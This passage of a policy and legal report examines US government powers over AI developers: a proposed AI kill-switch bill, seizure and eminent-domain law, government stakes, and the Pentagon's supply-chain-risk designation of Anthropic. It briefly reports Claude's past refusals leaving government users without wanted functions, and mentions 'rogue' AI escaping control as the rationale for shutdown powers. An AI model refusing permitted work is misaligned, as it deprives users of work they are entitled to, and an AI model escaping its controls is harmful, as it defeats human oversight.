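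CyberScoop's other concern is that foreign governments won't want to depend on American AI that Washington can turn off. This is harder to dismiss, but those governments already had reason to worry after the June order, and the bill would at least specify when a shutdown could happen.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an attack with it. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that a federal standard could create a "false baseline of safety", with companies that might otherwise have competed to be safer doing only the minimum required. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

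The sponsors say that no law currently guarantees that a developer can stop its own system, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for ordering a developer to do so. They point to the bill's graduated responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. Under the draft, the secretary only has to consider requiring a framework for these responses, although any emergency order must be proportionate to the incident. Lieu also says the bill would not dictate how companies build their models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Neither the press release nor *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article from his office, addresses the claim that a kill switch would be a backdoor.

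The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. It has cosponsors from both parties, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

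## Can the US government take over data centres or nationalize an AI company?

The June order left Anthropic in charge of its own staff, weights and computers. To run those computers itself, the government would need legal authority to take possession of them. To own the company, it would have to buy it or take it by eminent domain. Several laws allow temporary control of private facilities, but none mentions data centres. Most date from between 1916 and 1950, when Congress was thinking of factories, radio stations and power lines.

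| Law | When it applies | What the government can do | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, or wants to preserve US neutrality | Close, use or control radio stations and certain other devices | Just compensation for use or control |
| Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | The president proclaims a war or a threat of war | Close, use or control facilities for wire communication | Just compensation for use or control |
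| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The president wants prompt delivery of military goods | Order the goods, then take over the plant if the company refuses or fails | A fair price for goods and rent for the plant |
| Industrial mobilization law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | Order supplies, then take over the plant if the company refuses | A fair price for goods and rent for the plant |
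| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power | Terms the parties agree or, failing that, terms the Energy Department sets |

### Radio stations and wires

The law is section 606 in the U.S. Code and section 706 in the Communications Act. Besides radio stations, subsection (c) covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Servers emit some radiation in that range, as most electronics do. Bullock and colleagues think the wording could arguably cover most of the computers used for AI, but are unsure that courts would agree.

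The law's history counts against that reading. Congress rewrote the subsection in 1951 to deal with signals that might help an enemy navigate, and a server rack's emissions are too faint to guide a bomber. A president could more plausibly take over a data centre's satellite dish than its processors. Bullock and colleagues also write that no president has used the subsection. That seems right for computers, but the Code's notes list an executive order on the use and control of radio stations, issued on December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor.

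Subsection (d), which Congress added in January 1942, fits a data centre better but requires a war or the threat of one. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, pictures and sounds by cable, including the facilities and services incidental to sending them. A data centre that answers chatbot users over fibre-optic cables sends writing by cable. Its owner would argue that its machines only compute the answers, which other companies' networks carry. That argument would be stronger for a data centre that only trains models, since it hardly communicates with the public.

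The president decides how much compensation the owner is owed and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. Control under subsection (d) must end within six months after the war or threat ends.

### Plants that refuse an order

The president can use the Selective Service Act power without a war or a declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president must first order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company won't give the order priority, or fails to deliver the right goods on time and at a fair price, the president can immediately take possession of its plant and have a government agency run it. Wilful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

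Before placing an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which either house can disapprove the order. Almost any useful order for AI hardware would cost more than that. The Supreme Court ruled against one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so the disapproval power may be invalid, but a president who skipped the notice and waiting period would still be taking a legal risk.

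The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, formerly 10 U.S.C. 2538, has no such waiting period. It covers plants that make, or could readily switch to making, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces".

A chip factory fits both laws easily, because chips are manufactured goods that the military buys. A data centre fits less easily, because it mainly provides computing, which is a service. Neither law mentions services, although the DPA's allocation power does. Officials could argue that the model weights produced by a training run are an article. Even if a court agreed, officials could take over the data centre only after they had ordered a model and the company had refused or failed to deliver it. A company that fills its orders keeps its plant, so these laws mainly serve to pressure companies into filling orders.

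### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the only one of these powers that the government has recently directed at data centres. In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he was prepared to order the use of customers' backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page records an order for Texas on January 24. Two days later, the department issued a similar order, *Order No. 202-26-06*, for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

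PJM could direct data centres, including those of the largest cloud companies, to run their generators as a last resort before or during forced power cuts. The order exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, defence sites and 911 call centres, and it expired on January 31. Bisnow reported that data centres in PJM and Texas did not have to switch on their generators.

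The power has since become fairly routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led to emergency orders, 14 of which began in the first nine months of 2026. The department issued backup-generator orders to seven grid operators during the winter and issued seven more orders in the summer, though it is unclear how much the generators were used. On October 13, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another order covering large customers' backup power.

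These orders give the government some control over a data centre's electricity but not over its computing. If the generators can carry the whole load, the chips keep doing the same work for the same customers. Otherwise, the operator has to shut some machines down.

A data centre's owner might dispute whether the law covers it. The department's regulations (eCFR) apply section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates power generating facilities. They define an entity as, among other things, a private or public corporation, but add the word "utility" in brackets. A cloud company with diesel generators owns generating facilities, but it is not a utility in the ordinary sense.

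The secretary might also try to use the law to choose which data centres get power. The Congressional Research Service says the law allows almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs, and section 202(c) covers the "delivery" of electricity. On that reading, the secretary could tell a utility to supply a military AI project before a commercial one. But in September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. It held that the law covers only risks to the grid's reliability that need an immediate response from the department. Cutting off data centres during a real shortage would meet that test much more easily than favouring one because of the model it was training.

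The president has a stronger power over dams. The U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015) lets the government take possession of a federally licensed hydropower project when the president decides that the country's safety requires it. This could give the government control of a data centre's power supply, but not of the data centre itself.

### Truman and the steel mills

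Until it lapsed in 1953, Title II of the DPA gave the president a more direct power to requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities for national defence if the need was immediate and other ways of getting them on reasonable terms had failed. In 1951 Congress added a power to condemn land and buildings through the courts. Together these provisions would probably have covered a data centre and the servers in it.

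Title II was still in force during the most important American case on seizing industry. In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. A federal board had recommended a raise, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless they could increase their prices by more than the government would allow. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor stopped it.

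The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Truman did not claim to be acting under a statute. Title II and the Selective Service Act both allowed seizures, but he had not met their conditions, and his lawyers called Title II too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to settle labour disputes.

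Black then rejected the constitutional argument, holding that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take over private factories at home to keep them producing, and that lawmakers had to decide when the state may do so. The dissenters thought a president could act temporarily to keep up military programmes that Congress had already approved. The government gave back the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

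Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, under which a president's power depends on what Congress has done. The right-hand column shows how his three categories apply to a data centre.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate | The president seizes a facility after its owner refuses a valid order under a plant-seizure law |
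| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, and likely to depend on events | The president seizes servers in a crisis that no law addresses |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | At its lowest, because it rests only on powers that Congress cannot limit | The president ignores the conditions that Congress has placed on seizures |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A president who seized a data centre without relying on a statute would argue that the seizure belonged in the uncertain middle category because Congress had said nothing about data centres. He could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Iranian assets case, in which the Court treated related laws and Congress's long acceptance of similar deals as signs of approval.

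The owner would argue that the same laws show Congress's disapproval. Congress has said when the government may seize plants and communications facilities, usually requiring a war or a refused order, and it let the general requisition power lapse. A president who seized a data centre without meeting those conditions would be doing much what Truman did. The owner seems to have the better argument, at least if the government wants the machines for its own work. A court might be more forgiving if hackers were using the data centre to attack the power grid and the president sent troops to shut it down for a day, because the president would be stopping the machines rather than using them, and the action would be much more closely linked to the president's duty to repel attacks.

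The steel companies got their mills back after almost eight weeks. An AI company might win in court just as quickly and still permanently lose exclusive control of its model weights, because officials could copy them on the first day. A judge could order the officials to delete every copy, but would have trouble checking that they had.

### Running an industry in wartime

The railroads are an example of lawful government control of a whole industry. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took over most of the country's railroads under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. A new federal agency ran them as a single system, while the companies kept legal title. In 1918 Congress guaranteed each company an annual payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government returned the railroads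 in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

That payment formula suited an old industry with steady profits, but it would work badly for AI. Suppose a developer lost $5 billion in one year and $2 billion in the next, then made $8 billion in the third. Its average income would be about $330 million a year, a small fraction of what investors expected it to earn. A court might well decide that a payment based on that average fell short of just compensation.

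In the Second World War, the government mostly seized individual plants, often to end labour disputes, and generally left their managers in place. When the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward refused to cooperate in 1944, soldiers carried him out of his office. The Army also took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which had no other plant to serve its regular customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the company rent for the plant and compensation for any lasting loss of those customers. An AI developer shut out of its data centres could make the same claim, since its customers could switch to a competitor within days.

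### What buying an AI company would cost

To keep a company permanently against its owners' wishes, the government would need to use eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use in return for just compensation. Courts read "public use" broadly, and national security would almost certainly qualify. But the president needs authority from Congress, and existing laws authorizing such takings mostly concern land. An agency might be able to use them to take a data centre's land and building. Taking a whole AI company, including its shares, contracts and model weights, would almost certainly require a new law.

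Just compensation usually means the fair market value at the time of the taking. Anthropic's June 2026 valuation topped $900 billion. Taking the company at $900 billion would cost the government roughly as much as the United States spent on defence in fiscal year 2025, and nearly 70 times what Congress is known to have appropriated for Defense Production Act activities since fiscal year 2020. A 51 percent stake would cost $459 billion.

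The real figure could be well above or below this. Investors arrive at such valuations by buying small stakes, often with special rights attached, and nobody has bid for the whole company. A 20 percent disagreement between the two sides' experts would amount to $180 billion. The government's threats could also lower the price. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, argues that investors would mark down any developer whose technology they thought the state might take. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the taking itself, so shareholders would ask for the price from before the threats began.

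Occupying a data centre temporarily would be far cheaper. Suppose a very large one cost $40 billion, mostly for equipment that loses its value evenly over five years. The data centre would lose up to $8 billion in value each year, so a fair rent for six months might start at around $4 billion, before any claim for lost customers.

In *Youngstown*, Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise the money. This argument is stronger when the compensation could approach a trillion dollars.

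### The Atomic Energy Act

Supporters of a state AI monopoly often cite nuclear technology as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. The act banned private patents on nuclear weapons. It also made information about weapons and the production of fissionable material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, wherever the work took place. Because Congress created the monopoly by statute, it avoided the legal problem with Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which Congress had not authorized.

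A similar act for AI might make a federal agency the only legal owner of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Congress could probably pass one, though the government would have to compensate the owners and the law could be challenged on free speech grounds. But in 1946 the government already owned most of what it was monopolizing, because it had paid for the Manhattan Project. It had no trillion-dollar companies to buy out and no large civilian market to close down. Fissionable material was also rare and hard to make, whereas people can copy model weights in minutes, and many capable models are already public.

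Even the US government's nuclear monopoly relied on private companies. General Electric and Union Carbide ran some of the main production plants under contract, and in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then. A US government monopoly on AI would likewise control only American developers, and Chinese developers could continue their work.

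### Government shareholdings

The Trump administration has instead acquired stakes in companies by agreement. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* examines three of these deals. On August 22, 2025, President Trump announced that the government had taken a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, made under Title III of the DPA, could give the department 15 percent of the company and guarantees a minimum price for some of its rare earths. The government also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which reportedly gives it a say over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters abroad or cutting planned investment.

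No law expressly authorized any of these stakes. The government used money from the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes US semiconductor manufacturing, for its stake in Intel. The act neither allows nor forbids taking shares in return for subsidies. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required the government to obtain shares or options to buy them. The Commerce Department paid Intel its subsidies sooner and released it from many of its obligations under the grant. According to Lawfare, this probably met the letter of the law but went against its spirit, since the government gained shares and gave up some assurance that Intel would build factories.

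In the case of U.S. Steel, the government used its power to review foreign takeovers, because Japan's Nippon Steel needed approval to buy the company. The reviewing committee can impose conditions that reduce a national security risk, including a golden share. An AI company seeking a large foreign investment might face a similar demand if the committee had authority over the investment.

The main general limit is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which bars an agency from acquiring a company "to act as an agency" without specific legal authority. The government can say that a minority stake in Intel does not turn the chipmaker into a federal agency, but it would find it much harder to defend buying most of an AI developer to build models for the state. A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, but Lawfare points out that a company that has agreed to a deal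 is unlikely to sue over it. Competitors, other shareholders and companies that lose a grant for refusing to hand over shares might sue, though they would face procedural obstacles.

The size of the government's stake in these deals doesn't necessarily determine how much control it has. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It holds only one share in U.S. Steel, but can block some major decisions. Using the Intel approach to influence Anthropic would be expensive, since a 9.9 percent stake would cost about $89 billion at a $900 billion valuation. A golden share, like the one in U.S. Steel, could give the government a veto over selling the company or moving its research abroad at almost no cost, but the company would have to want something from the government in return.

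### Full, partial and soft nationalization

The technology entrepreneur Charles Jennings called for full nationalization in a 2023 essay for *Politico*, arguing that it was the only way to control AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI. He thought private start-ups could not handle the security risks. He imagined something closer to a defence contract or a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, and did not expect the state to buy the companies.

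Arrangements like these, in which companies stay private but the state sets much of their direction, are sometimes called soft nationalization. In partial nationalization, the government takes shares in a company. The Trump administration and some on the left support this, and Sanders quickly endorsed the government's stake in Intel. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott favour a "public option", a government-owned business that competes with private ones, in a range of industries. In AI, the government would build public data centres and models, which it would need to fund but could do without seizing anything.

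Opponents object for different reasons. In a 2024 essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought leaned against merging Western AI development into one project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. jhallard, in an essay written after the February dispute with Anthropic, worries more that coercion would drive away the people a developer depends on and leave the state with a company that had fallen behind.

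jhallard also describes how the government might end up in control without having planned it. Developers have committed to buying enormous amounts of compute on the assumption that they can keep raising money. If a political fight scared off investors, a developer might be unable to pay, and its failure could hurt the cloud and chip companies that rely on its spending. The government might then guarantee its debts in exchange for board seats, regular reports and more classified work.

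The scenario is invented, and jhallard explicitly sets the law aside, assuming that a determined government would find a way. *Youngstown* gives reason to doubt that assumption when a company resists, but it offers little protection to a company that needs a rescue. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, the government took stakes in banks and General Motors, using money from a law Congress had passed for the purpose, and later sold those stakes. Lawfare notes that since the 1950s the government has mostly held such stakes as temporary bailouts. An AI developer that asked for help on that scale would probably need Congress to provide the money, and Congress could then decide how much control to demand in return.

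## How much control does the US government gain through contracts and voluntary agreements?

Besides its powers to command companies, the US government has influence as a very large customer. Agencies have broad freedom to choose their suppliers, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). A company that dislikes an agency's terms can sell to someone else, so the government is not formally compelling it to accept them.

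But a buyer as large as the Pentagon can set terms for much of an industry. If it puts the same clause in all its AI contracts, every developer that wants military work has to accept it. Companies also need government approval to handle classified work. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting. A company that has been through this vetting can't be replaced quickly, but it also has a strong reason not to lose its position.

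The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier, which stops other companies from using its products in military work. This can cost the supplier far more than losing a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the measures the government took against it in early 2026 could cut its revenue that year by multiple billions of dollars if they all stayed in force. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value of up to about $100 million.

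### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared in a section on replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In negotiations with Anthropic, the department also wanted its contractors and subcontractors to be free to use the company's AI for any lawful purpose.

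The clause replaces a developer's own list of banned uses with whatever the law bans. The department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what the law allows, and a developer may never hear about a classified use that it would have disputed. The law may also be out of date. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use might be lawful only because Congress hasn't considered it. A developer's list can also be wrong, by banning something that Congress has considered and chosen to allow.

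Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by February, at least for unclassified work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Amodei attacked that deal in an internal memo, which the news site The Information later published. He wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater".

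Amodei was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, so his judgment is not neutral. But his memo suggests that the two companies took different approaches. Anthropic wanted written prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while OpenAI seems to have relied at least partly on technical safeguards. A written prohibition works only if the customer keeps its word, whereas a technical safeguard can block a request even if the customer doesn't. But the safeguard has to identify the request from its content, and a request to match phone records with names may look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or ordinary Americans.

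### What followed Anthropic's refusal

On February 27, Trump told federal agencies in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation in his own post and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have prevented an airline that carried troops from using Claude to answer passengers' complaints.

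Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, the Department of Homeland Security's leadership had ordered staff to block them, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

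Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, relying on two laws that define the term differently. The government uses such designations to keep compromised products out of sensitive systems and normally reserves them for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
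| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| What Hegseth found | Exclusion was necessary and less intrusive measures were not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest in acting immediately |
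| Result in court | A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on September 25 |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work.

In the California case, the department's reasoning came from a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on March 2. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4 he emailed Amodei about draft contract language, saying "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer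 ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic filed cases in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation under section 3252, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute.

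Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government had praised Claude and granted the company security clearances. Officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Both February 27 posts also attacked the company's ideology.

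She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by labelling Anthropic a security risk and barring it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. A hearing might have corrected the memo's mistaken assumption that Anthropic could still access a model on the military's systems.

Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth's letters to Congress also omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers.

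Her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported. The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. That appeal was on hold while both sides waited for the decision in Washington.

### The ruling in Washington

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, and heard it on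 May 19.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on his reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed Congress was concerned with bad motives. The majority answered that people can manipulate something without meaning harm, and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive.

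Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts did not directly contradict each other on the statutes, because "any person" who might "manipulate" a product covers far more than "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system. Their views of the evidence are harder to reconcile. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. But any update would be a new model, which the department tests and can decline to deploy.

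The majority's argument was stronger when it relied on Claude's past refusals. Anthropic had since fixed the problems the majority cited, but they showed that training choices can leave a government user without a function it wants. The same is true of any model trained to refuse requests, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon might designate the developer of any such model if a refusal got in the way of military work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* likewise suggests that the law could be used against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs.

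The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. But in August the same court had sided on due process with Hesai, a company on the government's public list of Chinese military companies. Lin read that decision as requiring the government to give notice before applying such a label unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Hegseth had declared that Anthropic's case involved an urgent national security interest, although the department gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

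On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

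For now, the designation under section 4713 remains in force. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and they may have to certify that they don't, which would require them to check which of the software they buy contains Claude. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence companies.

### A supplier's veto or a political punishment?

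The government argues that a military supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know that it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment is just as dangerous if the developer meant well. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. If that is accurate, the officials' objection is understandable, because a private company that does not answer to voters would have been making a wartime decision over the phone.

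The government also argued that cancelling Anthropic's contracts would not have been enough, because other contractors' products could still contain Claude. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors, and that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo. Still, the concern is the best explanation for why the exclusion covers military contractors as well as the department.

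It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to ban business that had nothing to do with the military. Critics see those steps as punishment, and seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties argued this in an October brief to the appeals court. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their description of the process as "conclusion first and justification later", since Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They warned that no developer could promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it designated. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also backed it in court in their personal capacities.

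The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is strong for the February 27 orders, which went well beyond any plausible military need and could not be fully defended by the government. It is weaker for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, because the department had a real interest in tools without a supplier's conditions. But the department could have met much of that interest by not renewing its contracts, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Officials' continued interest in Anthropic also makes it hard to believe they feared sabotage. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

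Michael's explanation has shifted from hidden backdoors to contract terms. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on November 20 he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. This complaint is broader than the original dispute, which was about two prohibited uses.

### Agreements without compulsion

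The government has also sought promises that do not depend on a purchase. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share their models with the government before release. Developers can legally decline, but the Commerce Department's export letter ten days later gave them a reason to take part. The promises Anthropic made to get that letter withdrawn have more force than the framework, because the department can bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks them.

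On September 29, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, AP reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

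A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might still face lawsuits from customers or shareholders, but only for misleading them, not for having a dangerous model. The audits could matter more, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. Unlike a Pentagon contract, the accord doesn't give the government a right to use anything.

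Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the president's preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Clayton is also responsible for planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*.

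The announcement created no new legal power over developers, because only Congress can do that. Clayton can advise the president and coordinate agencies that already have such powers. On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with him. Its job, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraud. This group has more direct power than Clayton's because prosecutors can bring charges under existing law, but its stated targets are people who compromise AI systems rather than developers that decline to share them.

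### What can a company refuse?

A developer can legally refuse an "any lawful use" clause, a request to test its model before release and a place in the White House accord. The risk of refusing depends largely on how much of its business involves the government. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement and still attract investors. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, even though the Pentagon's exclusion was in force. The shares fell back towards the offer price before trading opened the next day, but one morning's price move is weak evidence of how much the designation cost the company.

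A start-up that sells mainly to the military has much less choice, because it may have no other customers if it rejects the standard clause, and it would struggle to pay for eight months of litigation in two courts. Contractors that built products on Claude had no say in Anthropic's decision, but they must replace Claude in their military work or risk breaching their own contracts.

Excluding a supplier can also deprive the government of a product it uses. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using it for "war activities". The designation kept Claude out of contractors' military work, but it gave the department no right to use the model without Anthropic's two restrictions.

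## What can China's government require of AI companies?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, challenged the consequences in two courts and kept most of its business. A Chinese developer that refused the People's Liberation Army would be in a much weaker position. Chinese laws give companies broad duties to help with intelligence work and national defence, and the Communist Party can influence a company without using those laws. But there seems to be no public record of officials using the strongest of them to take a Chinese developer's model. The best-documented instructions to the industry were informal guidance on which chips to buy and where staff could travel.

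### The National Intelligence Law

Officials can use the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) without first declaring an emergency. Four of its articles matter most to an AI company.

| Article | What it provides | How officials might apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Organizations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep its secrets | As a general duty to help, which names no particular asset |
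| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations | As a limit on what they ask for, though the article gives companies no procedure for objecting |
| 14 | Intelligence agencies may ask organizations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation | To ask for user records, a copy of a model or an engineer's help |
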